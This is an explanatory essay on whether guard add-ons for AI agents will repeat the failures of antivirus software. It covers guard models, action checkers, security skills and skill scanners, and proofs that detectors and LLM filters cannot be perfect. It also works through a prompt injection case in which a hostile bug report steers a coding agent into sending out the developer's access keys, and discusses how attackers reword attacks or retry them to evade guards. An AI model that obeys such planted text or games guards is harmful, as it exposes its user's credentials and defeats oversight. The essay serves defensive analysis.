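# Will guard add-ons for AI agents repeat the failures of antivirus software?

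## What antivirus software and agent guards do

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs (malware) on a computer and blocks or removes them. Similar products now exist for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send email or browse the web, with some of its user's permissions. A guard add-on is any component added to an agent to detect or prevent harmful inputs or actions. Some are classifiers, some are programs that check commands, and some are just written instructions.

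Makers of agent guards often compare them to antivirus software. Help Net Security's *HOL Guard*, for example, presents a free tool of that name as an "open-source antivirus for AI agents". Antivirus software has had some well-known failures, and whether agent guards will repeat them depends first on how alike the two kinds of product are.

### Agents, privilege and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the user's request and any results so far, and then writes either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request to do something, such as open a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats.

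A program's privileges determine what it may read, change or run. On Windows, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the SYSTEM account have the most privileges. An agent usually has far fewer, but on a developer's laptop it may still have most of the developer's, including access to source code and passwords and the ability to publish software. TechInformed lists five risk areas from guidance on agents by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, and privilege comes first. CISA (2026), the American agency among them, also names privilege escalation as a risk in its notice of the guidance.

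Most guard add-ons aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends out meeting reminders with documents attached. It needs permission to read local files and to send email, and those two permissions are also all an attacker needs to steal the files. The attacker only has to change what the agent does with access it already has, and doesn't need to break into its software.

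*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The usual defences try to add one by detecting injection attempts, training models to favour real instructions, or marking which text is data. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", which ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains as a component that an attacker with fewer privileges can get to make requests on the attacker's behalf. The ITPro article also reports the agency's view that the problem may never go away completely. If that is right, a guard that is itself a language model probably shares some of the weakness of the agent it guards.

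### How an antivirus engine works

The engine is the core of an antivirus product. It opens and analyses files to determine whether they are malicious. Much of this happens through on-access scanning. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a US government standard from 2013, defines this as scanning each file when someone downloads, opens or runs it. If the engine finds malware, it tries to remove the malicious part and keep the file. If that fails, it deletes the file or quarantines it in an isolated store.

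Some antivirus checks take longer than others, so their order matters. *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) describes the sequence in DAVFI, an antivirus system with documented internals. When a program accesses a file, kernel drivers notify an analysis service. The service first looks for the file on a list of harmless ones, so that it doesn't repeatedly scan Windows itself. Next it compares the file with signatures, the stored patterns that identify malware the vendor already knows. It then checks the file's structure, which catches some programs that no legitimate developer would produce. Only the remaining files go to the slow stage, heuristics, which are rules for judging files that match neither the list nor a signature.

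Commercial engines are harder to describe because most are black boxes to outsiders, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) points out. Microsoft is fairly open about the design of Defender Antivirus and lists sixteen engines, split between the user's computer and the company's cloud. The heuristics engine looks for traits that resemble those of known malware, to catch new or modified versions. An emulation engine runs a suspicious program in a simulated environment, because much malware is packed and shows its real content only when it runs. Behaviour monitoring watches running programs and blocks certain sequences of actions.

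If these checks don't settle whether a file is malicious, the computer sends a description of it, or the file itself, to the cloud, where larger models examine it. Defender can block the file until the answer arrives, usually within seconds. Defender also has an engine that scans every process's command line before the process starts. This engine closely resembles the agent guards described below.

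All this requires high privilege. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives the reasons why security firms put drivers in the kernel:

- A kernel driver receives notice of events across the whole system, such as new processes and changed files, and can block them.
- It can load early in the start-up sequence, before malware that targets that stage.
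- It can be faster, for instance when it inspects heavy network traffic.
- It resists tampering, even by an attacker who already has administrator rights.

The antivirus firm Sophos has five kernel drivers. Watkiss explains in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* that the main one can suspend an activity until a Sophos service returns a decision, which lets the software prevent an attack rather than only record it. Watkiss also notes that a kernel driver can shut down any process, including security software, and that malware campaigns commonly exploit this. Antivirus firms therefore had good reasons to compete with attackers for the most privileged position on the machine.

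Running antivirus software in the kernel makes a computer less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can. In July 2024, a fault in a kernel driver from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. A year later, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform that lets antivirus products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do.

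### Four forms of guard add-on

Guard add-ons come in four main forms. They differ in what they read, and even more in whether they can stop anything.

| Form | What it reads | What it can block | Whose permissions it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | The agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions | Nothing directly: it returns a label, and the software around the agent acts on it | Those of the program that runs it, which can be few |
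| Action checker | Each command or other tool call, before it runs | That call | Often the user's; as part of a system-wide security product, possibly far more |
| Security skill | Nothing: the agent's own model reads it | Nothing by force: the model may refuse to act | The agent's |
| Skill scanner | The files of a skill or plugin, before installation | The installation | Those of the user or marketplace that runs it |

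A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Some guard models judge a single message, while others judge the agent's whole course of action. One example of the second kind is AlignmentCheck, part of LlamaFirewall, a set of defences from Meta. *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes it as a large language model that compares the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the goal the user stated at the start. If the agent departs from that goal, LlamaFirewall stops it. This can in principle catch an attack with new wording, because AlignmentCheck detects the change in the agent's behaviour. However, it requires a second large model, which has to read much of the same material as the first.

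An action checker approves or blocks each command that an agent proposes. One example is Safe AI, from the antivirus brand Norton. Norton's *FAQ* describes several checks that the product runs in parallel. Pattern-based rules on the user's computer look for dangerous commands, such as one that would delete the whole home directory. An online lookup compares web addresses with Norton's list of malicious sites. Another check examines software packages and would flag one that appeared two hours ago with a name one letter away from that of a popular library. Each check produces a signal with a confidence score, and the product uses the combined signals to allow the command, ask the user, or deny it.

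Most of this resembles an antivirus engine. The rules are heuristics, and the lookup is a cloud reputation service. One difference is that Norton's rules are public, so both users and attackers can inspect them.

Abaev and colleagues point out that checking one call at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. An agent might save sensitive data to a temporary file and then email that file, and each step would look ordinary on its own. Their system therefore also compares the order of the calls with sequences it recorded while the agent was doing legitimate work.

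Security skills are unlike the other guards. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user adds to an agent to equip it for some task. A security skill contains security instructions for the agent's own model to follow. It is easy to add and needs no new program with new permissions, but it enforces nothing. The instructions enter the same context as the attacker's text, and the model that has to apply them is the one under attack. Antivirus software has no real counterpart to this, and the closest comparison is probably the advice that companies give their staff about suspicious attachments.

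Skill scanners inspect skills and plugins before anyone installs them, much as an antivirus program scans a download. Bitdefender, a Romanian antivirus firm, offers a free scanner for skills written for the agent OpenClaw. It compares the skill's files with a library of patterns for threats such as hidden back doors and attempts to send data out. According to Bitdefender, an AI model then reviews what the comparison flagged. This review should reduce false alarms (harmless items marked as harmful), but it would not catch an attack that matched no pattern.

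Some products fit more than one form. Norton's action checker can also look for hidden instructions in the web pages and files that an agent reads, as guard models do.

### A bug report with hostile text in it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug reported on a project's public website, where anyone can file a report. The report describes a real fault, but it also contains text addressed to AI agents, meant to make the agent send the developer's access keys to an outside server.

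A skill scanner checked the developer's skills when they were installed, but it never scans the bug report. It could have helped only if the attacker had hidden the same text in a skill.

The agent now makes a tool call to fetch the report. A guard model that covers inputs can read the text before the agent's model does, and if it labels the report unsafe, the surrounding software can withhold it. The guard model may mistakenly pass a hostile report or reject an honest one. Rejecting honest reports is a real risk in software projects, where a report about a security flaw can look a lot like an attack.

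If the bug report gets through, it enters the agent's context, which is the only point where a security skill can help. The skill may tell the model to treat anything in a bug report as information and never as an order, but this works only if the model follows that instruction instead of the attacker's.

If the attack succeeds at this stage, the agent proposes a command that reads the keys, and then one that sends them out. An action checker examines both and can block them without recognising the hostile text, because a rule against reading key files or sending data to unfamiliar servers applies whatever the reason for the command. But if the attacker's command resembles the agent's normal work, the checker has little basis for blocking it. A guard model that compares actions with the user's goal could also block the commands, since fixing the bug did not require the developer's keys.

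An ordinary antivirus engine would probably detect nothing, because the bug report is plain text and the agent runs legitimate programs under the developer's own account.

Attacks of roughly this kind already happen. In *AI Agents Targeted Through Malicious GitHub Repositories*, Anton-Aanei reported in November 2026 that Bitdefender had found 22 malicious links on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The links led to files that make AI coding tools run a hidden program. Instead of a bug report, as in the example above, the attackers used the rules and configuration files that these tools read to understand a project.

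### Agent guards from antivirus firms

Antivirus firms, including Bitdefender and Norton, are moving into this market. Bitdefender (2026) announced a guard called AI Guardian on 30 September. *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (Sugue, 2026) describes it as a free test version that runs as a background service on Macs and works with two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The guard compares each action the agent attempts with a policy that sets which tools, files and actions are permitted. It then returns a verdict of allow, flag or block and logs the decision. It analyses prompts on the user's machine, but some checks, such as the reputation of web addresses, use Bitdefender's cloud. Bitdefender also says that the guard detects prompt injection, inspects skills before they run and controls access to passwords and keys.

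To show the need for AI Guardian, Bitdefender cited research in which more than 1,300 attacks through tampered tools succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 agents, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model. Sugue does not give an attack success rate for agents with AI Guardian installed, or a false-alarm rate.

CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 crash, sells to businesses. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September and says the product finds the agents running on a company's computers, including unapproved ones, and blocks those the company does not permit. It also says the product traces each action on a machine back to the prompt and tool call that led to it, and detects attacks on agents. The announcement uses the future tense for some parts, including a central gateway for a company's AI traffic.

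According to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, the product uses the same Falcon sensor that CrowdStrike's customers already run. Microsoft counted four of that sensor's kernel drivers when it analysed the 2024 crash. On Windows, then, this agent guard seems to be built on an antivirus-style product with the highest privileges.

Norton and its sister brand Avast use a lighter design, which connects to the agent's tool calls through Sage, an engine from their parent company, Gen. Avast includes Sage even in its free antivirus, so this type of guard could reach many people who never looked for one.

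### Five failures to test for

Antivirus software has stopped a great deal of malware. Microsoft says Defender blocks five billion threats a month. The five complaints below are about where antivirus software falls short. Each may or may not be true, and each implies a prediction about agent guards.

1. Altered attacks get through. NIST wrote in 2013 that antivirus software was highly effective against known malware and much less so against malware that attackers customise for each victim. Agent guards face the same problem if an adaptive attacker, who knows the guard or can probe it, only has to reword the attack.
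2. Test scores overstate protection in use. Microsoft's description of Defender advertises 100% coverage in a 2023 industry evaluation. The claim is that customers get less than such numbers suggest, and that the same will be true of guards with high scores on a fixed set of attacks.
3. The defender becomes a way in. An antivirus engine opens hostile files with high privileges, so a flaw in the engine can hand those privileges to an attacker. Guards also have to process hostile material, and some of them hold more privileges than the agent does.
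4. Errors and updates stop legitimate work. A false alarm can block a harmless program, and a bad update can stop the whole machine. A guard that must approve every action could halt an agent in either way.
5. Users trust it too much. People who feel protected may take risks that they would otherwise avoid, such as giving an agent wider permissions or approving its requests unread. The marketing encourages this: Norton tells customers that with Safe AI they can "confidently let AI agents do more for you".

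## What theory says a detector can and cannot guarantee

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can correctly sort all software into viruses and harmless programs. Researchers later proved similar results about the filters that guard language models. These proofs concern perfect detectors, so their implications for a real product depend on their definitions and assumptions.

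### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen set out the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in a journal paper, *Computer Viruses* (1987). By his definition, a virus is a program that infects others, meaning that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into their code. A perfect detector would accept any program as input, always finish, and answer "virus" for every virus and "not a virus" for everything else. The proof shows that this is impossible:

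1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists, and call it D.
2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. Imagine a program P that runs D on P's own code. If D answers "virus", P stops. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs.
3. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. P is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. P is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
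5. D has to give one of these answers, so it is not perfect after all.

Nothing in the argument depends on how D works. It applies to signatures, heuristics and AI models alike, and a faster computer doesn't help.

Cohen also considered detecting viruses by what a program does instead of by its code. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, even though this is a normal use of a compiler. A detector would have to tell legitimate uses of an operation from illegitimate ones, and Cohen argued that no program can do this perfectly either. Agent guards have much the same problem when an agent sends an email that could be a meeting reminder or a way to steal files.

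### A virus that no detector gets right

Cohen's proof produces a different troublesome program for each detector, so it does not rule out a perfect detector for one particular virus. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have no perfect detector, even when an antivirus firm has a copy and has analysed it completely. Their example is a polymorphic virus, which changes its code as it spreads and is therefore a family of programs. The family is so varied that, for any detector, there is a program that contains that detector and spreads only if the detector fails to flag it. Flagging this program is therefore a false alarm, and not flagging it misses a member of the family.

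The result also holds under a looser definition, which allows the detector to name the wrong virus as long as the program is infected with something. The detector still either flags a program that never spreads or misses one that does.

Chess and White thought this had little practical effect. No user would complain if an antivirus product flagged a program full of viral code that happened never to spread. Real products would raise false alarms on an enormous number of possible programs, but nobody minds because those programs are not on anyone's computer. Chess and White considered detection acceptable if it caught all the working copies of a virus, preferably with some minor variants, and wrongly flagged hardly any of the programs that people actually have. They saw Cohen's theorem as useful mainly for dismissing, without further study, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and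 unknown".

### Detectors that make mistakes

The proofs rule out a detector that always answers, never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector can easily avoid misses by blocking everything, or avoid false alarms by blocking nothing. Cohen suggested that defenders accept some errors of both kinds to catch many viruses. He noted that every virus can be caught by some detector and every detector can be evaded by some virus, so he expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. He also pointed out that viruses cannot spread freely where the system restricts what may run or what users may share, though he doubted that most users could work under the strictest limits.

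A detector could also be allowed to run indefinitely without answering. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) analyses this case for a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI agent may run. If the rule forbids some action, watching a program will eventually reveal any violation. But no amount of watching can clear every safe program, because the next step might be the forbidden one.

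Pérez-Acle also measured how often this problem arises, using 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% of which were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length, while a test of 128 steps missed none. But when each program was written to contradict a particular gatekeeper, the seven gatekeepers that used quicker methods, such as searching the code for the forbidden operation or running the program for half the time limit, were wrong in every trial. Only a gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right.

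Random programs are not much like real software, so these percentages don't carry over to real products. But a real detector can probably also be almost perfect on programs that weren't designed to fool it and still fail every time on programs that were.

### Filters for language models

Guard models often have to judge the meaning of the text they read. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that such filters cannot be perfect. One builds on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can write programs, and the theorem rules out a filter that blocked every harmful program and no others. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does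 not strictly apply to real machines.

Their other argument does cover texts of limited length. If a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user asks for, and the user can reverse the change, the rewritten answer is as harmful as the original. A filter that sees only the output cannot determine how it was rewritten. Any text might therefore be a rewritten harmful one, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything. More computing power would not help, because the text does not contain the missing information.

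The assumptions only partly fit deployed guards. Language models in 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, though Glukhov and colleagues expected code-running tools to fix this. Many agent guards also receive the input and tool calls as well as the output, and the strict result does not apply to a filter that evaluates all of these together. The standard is also very demanding, since a text counts as harmful if its reader might be able to decode it into something harmful.

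A filter may also fail because it has too little time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no input filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. Such a puzzle can be set so that the model has time to solve it but the faster filter does not.

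Ball and colleagues also have a version that defeats much stronger filters, namely any that run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical meaning of "efficient". This version assumes that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. That seems a remote risk for someone who installs a guard on a well-known commercial agent.

The assumption about speed is realistic for many guards. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version of the paper, Ball and colleagues point out that the largest model in Meta's Llama Guard series had about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models such as GPT-5. A much larger guard would add cost and delay. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also describes the usual production arrangement as a separate guard model that checks only inputs and outputs. Some guards, such as Meta's AlignmentCheck,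 do use a large model. The theorem about input filters does not apply to a guard as powerful as the agent, but the guard's owner then has to make sure that the guard itself is trustworthy.

The assumption about the model is harder to accept. Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every fast filter by constructing one, and in 2025 they conceded that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that an outside filter should work with any model it is attached to. They also cite evidence that real models sometimes behave unexpectedly, and in small experiments they got harmful prompts past real filters. Their work is a good reason to distrust a guarantee that covers all models, but it does not prove that a particular guard must fail on a particular agent. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the theorem.

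Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. But it concerns outputs whose harm is very hard to work out, such as a complex business plan with bad effects years later. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A command that sends access keys to an unknown server is closer to the easy case.

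### Judging text and checking actions

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) brings many of these results under one rule. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. An exact guard is therefore possible for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on programs that would do harm when run.

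An action checker can provably enforce a list of forbidden actions with no misses and no false alarms, provided the defender can write the list and the checker sees every action and can stop each one. The checker only has to recognise the next action, not predict what the agent will do. When a coding agent reads a hostile bug report, a rule against opening the key files could be enforced this way, but a guard model that judges whether the report is hostile has no such guarantee.

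However, a list of actions doesn't capture every kind of harm. Writing a file is usually harmless, but what the agent writes may be harmful, and then the checker has to judge content again.

Some attacks work because the agent lacks information that no list can supply. Suppose an email tells an agent that a manager has approved a payment. Making the payment is right if the email is true and a serious mistake if it is false, and the agent may have no way to check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues on these grounds that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate actions. The argument is informal and depends on what the agent can verify. For instance, a company could keep approvals in a secure database and let the agent look them up.

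### False alarms when attacks are rare

Real detectors make errors, so it matters how many they make and how common attacks are. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are hostile. The guard detects 95% of hostile actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

| | Hostile actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
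| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 106 of the alerts is genuine. If the guard caught all 100 hostile actions, the genuine share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. But cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be genuine.

People often misjudge a detector's alarms because they forget how rare the thing it looks for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this idea to systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. His example was a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the system detected every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson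 expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before the share of genuine ones fell that low. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

An action checker on an agent has a similar problem. If it blocks everything it flags, it stops 9,999 harmless actions along with the 95 hostile ones. If it asks the user instead, the right answer will be "allow" more than 99 times out of 100, and the user will probably get into the habit of giving it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that wait before responding.

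A flagged action is still about 94 times as likely to be hostile as an average one, so it makes sense to examine flagged actions more carefully. Antivirus engines similarly send doubtful files to the cloud for a further check. If a second check had the same error rates as the guard, and its mistakes were unrelated to the guard's, about 90 hostile and 100 harmless actions would remain flagged, but roughly five more attacks would be missed.

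### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. Suppose a guard stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others. The probability that the guard stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. After 459 attempts, that probability reaches 99%. If the guard stopped 99.9% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it would again be about 63%.

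Real attempts are often not independent. An adaptive attacker learns from each blocked attempt, so later attempts may have a much higher than 1% chance of succeeding.

If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, 100 copies of one attack either all fail or all pass. With a 1% chance that the text is one the guard misses, the probability of any success is 1%, compared with 63% for 100 independent attacks. An attacker who sends one text to 100 companies with the same guard will usually get into none of them and occasionally into all of them. If the guard's verdicts vary at random, the outcome lies somewhere in between, because a text that fails once may pass later.

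Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the result, he warns that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it.

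Defenders can also learn from earlier attempts. If someone notices the first few blocked attacks, they can suspend the attacker's account or update the guard, and later attempts will be less likely to succeed. Antivirus firms do this when they turn one customer's infection into a signature for everyone else. Learning this way depends on somebody noticing the real alerts, which is hard if they are among thousands of false ones.

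### Why an imperfect detector can still be useful

Rice's theorem implies that any detector that checks the behaviour of unrestricted programs will have misses, false alarms or both, but it doesn't show that such a detector is useless. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) comes close to concluding that it is. The paper uses the theorem to argue that governing AI by checking its behaviour "fails structurally", and that better algorithms can only give better approximations.

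Amer and colleagues give a formal reason why the inference fails. Ordinary use of a model can be described by assigning a probability to every text it might produce. Some finite set of texts will account for more than 99.9% of that use. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else lets nothing forbidden through, and wrongly blocks a permitted text less than once in 1,000 uses. The same argument works for any percentage below 100. This design is impractical because there is no general method for building such guards. But it proves that the impossibility theorems set no minimum on a guard's average error, even for policies that no guard can enforce perfectly.

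A low average error is not enough either, because attackers don't behave like average users. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss is at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the guard is in ordinary use. Suppose 1 use in 10,000 is hostile, half of these attacks succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The loss then averages $5 per use across all uses, honest and hostile.

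Antivirus software is imperfect but useful. Cohen's proof is older than most of the industry, yet products such as Defender stop a great deal of malware. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

Vassilev reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Giving the guard more computing power may help up to a point. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more computing power, but levelled off above zero.

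The harm from the attacks a detector misses depends on what an attacker gains from one success. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 spam messages has solved most of the problem, but a guard that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to steal a company's access keys may not have, because the attacker needs to steal the keys only once.

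## Laboratory tests of antivirus detection

No antivirus product can be perfect, so the share of malware it misses matters in practice. In 2026 the main testing laboratories reported detection rates above 99% for most products, while researchers at a university and a government laboratory have measured rates of roughly 45% to 75%. Much of the difference probably comes from the test methods and the choice of files.

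### How laboratories test a product

The simplest method is to have the product scan a stored collection of malicious files, without running any, and count how many it flags. This is cheap and easy to repeat. But Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues point out in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018) that a file has no behaviour to analyse if it never runs, so this method doesn't test a product's behaviour monitoring.

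A live test runs the malware on a computer that has the product installed. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) combines the two methods. The laboratory scans each sample offline and online, then runs whatever the scans missed. The product fails on a sample if it doesn't prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time. In March 2026, 20 consumer products faced 10,000 samples on an up-to-date version of Windows 11. These are some of the results:

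| | Flagged in offline scan | Flagged in online scan | Stopped in total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Norton | 96.3% | 98.7% | 99.97% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, the online scan missed about 320 of the 10,000 samples, but only 21 infected the computer. The protections that act when a file runs stopped more than 90% of the samples that the scan missed. Panda's result also shows why laboratories test harmless files. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that a product can easily get a high malware score with loose rules that also flag legitimate programs. The laboratory lowers the award of any product with more than ten false alarms.

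Some live tests start from a malicious web address, so products can also get credit for blocking the site. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used about 200 such addresses. AVLab, a Polish laboratory, used 2,766 samples in 2025 and found that products stopped 73% of them before they ran and 27% afterwards. Avast blocked all 2,766. Comodo blocked all but one of the 2,523 it was tested on, and AVLab traced the miss to a Comodo operator who had manually mislabelled the file. AVLab has since raised its pass mark from 99% to 99.6%. So many products score at or near 100% that the test is of little use for comparing them.

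A retrospective test measures how well a product handles malware its vendor has not yet seen. The tester stops updating the product on a certain date, then tests it on malware that first appeared later. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) describes an AV-Comparatives test in which 16 outdated products scanned more than 23,000 samples from a single week, and half of the products earned the top rank. AV-Comparatives later added a stage in which it ran the malware. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), it stopped updating the products on 7 March and used 1,200 widespread samples that appeared shortly afterwards.

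The most recent test on AV-Comparatives' list of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* dates from 2015. Cloud lookup may be part of the reason there are no later ones, since a tester can freeze the antivirus program on its own computer but not the vendor's servers.

### How evasion changed the products

Because signatures match only known malware, malware authors began releasing many slightly different versions of the same program. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) cites a Microsoft survey that counted more than 45,000 new variants of three kinds of malware in the second half of 2006. The Storm worm's operators released new variants fast enough to keep evading signatures.

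Every new variant can leave customers exposed until the vendor finds it, analyses it and sends out a signature. Oberheide and colleagues measured this delay with 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007. They scanned the samples with one McAfee signature file from each week of a year. McAfee eventually detected 5,147 of them, on average 48 days after they were collected, but still missed the other 29% with the last file.

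They also scanned the collection with ten antivirus engines, using signatures from the day after collection ended. The engines detected an average of 73.9% of the samples from the last three months, but only 59.6% of those from the last week. Individual engines ranged from 39.6% to 78.5% on the last week's samples. These figures are rough because, at about 20 new samples a day, the last week included only about 140 files, but detection was clearly lower for newer malware.

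Other studies from the period also found delays in detection. The Register's *Anti-virus defences even shakier than feared* (2010) reports a study by the firm Cyveillance in which products detected less than 19% of malware on its first day and 61.7% after 30 days. Vendors objected that the study had tested only signatures. In tests by NSS Labs, reported by Krebs on Security (2010), most products took more than 45 hours on average to detect the latest threats from malicious websites. *Commercial Antivirus Software Effectiveness* (Sukwong, Kim and Hoe, 2011) compared six commercial products because malware remained pervasive despite widespread use of antivirus software.

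Antivirus vendors added emulation and heuristics to detect malware that hid its real content or rewrote itself as it spread. Emulating a program takes time, and heuristics cause false alarms because legitimate programs can have some of the traits they flag. Engines also became more complex, and Oberheide and colleagues list flaws in the code that unpacks files among the vulnerabilities found in antivirus products.

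As variants multiplied, analysts could not write rules for all of them, so vendors turned to machine learning. A model learns from large collections of malicious and harmless files, then judges files it has never seen. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues tested how much this helps. The team, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran eight commercial detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. For each trial, they put one file on a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited another 90 seconds.

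About 1,000 of the malicious files were programs nobody had seen before. The two signature-based products detected about 4% of these, while the four machine-learning products designed for the same job detected 28% to 46%. Two other machine-learning detectors, one of which watched network traffic, detected almost 60%. But the signature-based products were competitive on known malicious programs, detecting 68% and 77% of them, compared with 60% to 94% for machine learning. About 23% of the new programs got past all eight detectors, compared with 2% of the known ones.

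Machine learning therefore greatly improved detection of new malware but still missed much of it. A model can also be deliberately fooled. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber reported a general way to make Cylance's machine-learning product accept malware it had previously flagged.

Behaviour monitoring targets malware that looks harmless until it runs. Even a well-disguised file has to do something harmful eventually. But by then the malware is already running, so the product has to detect it quickly and may need to repair damage. In AVLab's 2025 tests, products took an average of 26 seconds to deal with an incident.

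KAIST CSRC's *Is antivirus software actually getting better* (2026) reported much lower detection of running malware than AV-Comparatives did. The South Korean research centre tested nine unnamed products every quarter from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Detection at download rose from around 50% in 2024 to over 70% in 2025, but detection when the malware ran was less than half as high. The researchers suggest that some products flag less at this stage because they have little time for analysis and need to avoid false alarms.

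Cloud lookup shortens the wait for new signatures because the vendor's servers draw on reports from millions of other computers. According to AV-Comparatives, keeping some detection rules in the cloud also stops malware authors from adapting to them quickly. However, the product then depends on an internet connection. McAfee's scanner flagged 99.2% of the March 2026 samples online but only 86.1% offline. Some files may also leave the user's computer, and Oberheide and colleagues thought many law firms would refuse to allow this.

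### Combining several engines

Oberheide and colleagues proposed sending each new file to a central service that runs several antivirus engines at once. On malware from the previous week, detection rose from an average of 59.6% with one engine to 77.6% with two, 84.8% with three and 94.4% with all ten.

This is a large gain, but the ten engines together still missed about one sample in 18. If their misses were unrelated, engines with these individual scores would together have missed fewer than one in 10,000. Some malware is evidently hard for every engine to detect, so adding more engines helps less and less.

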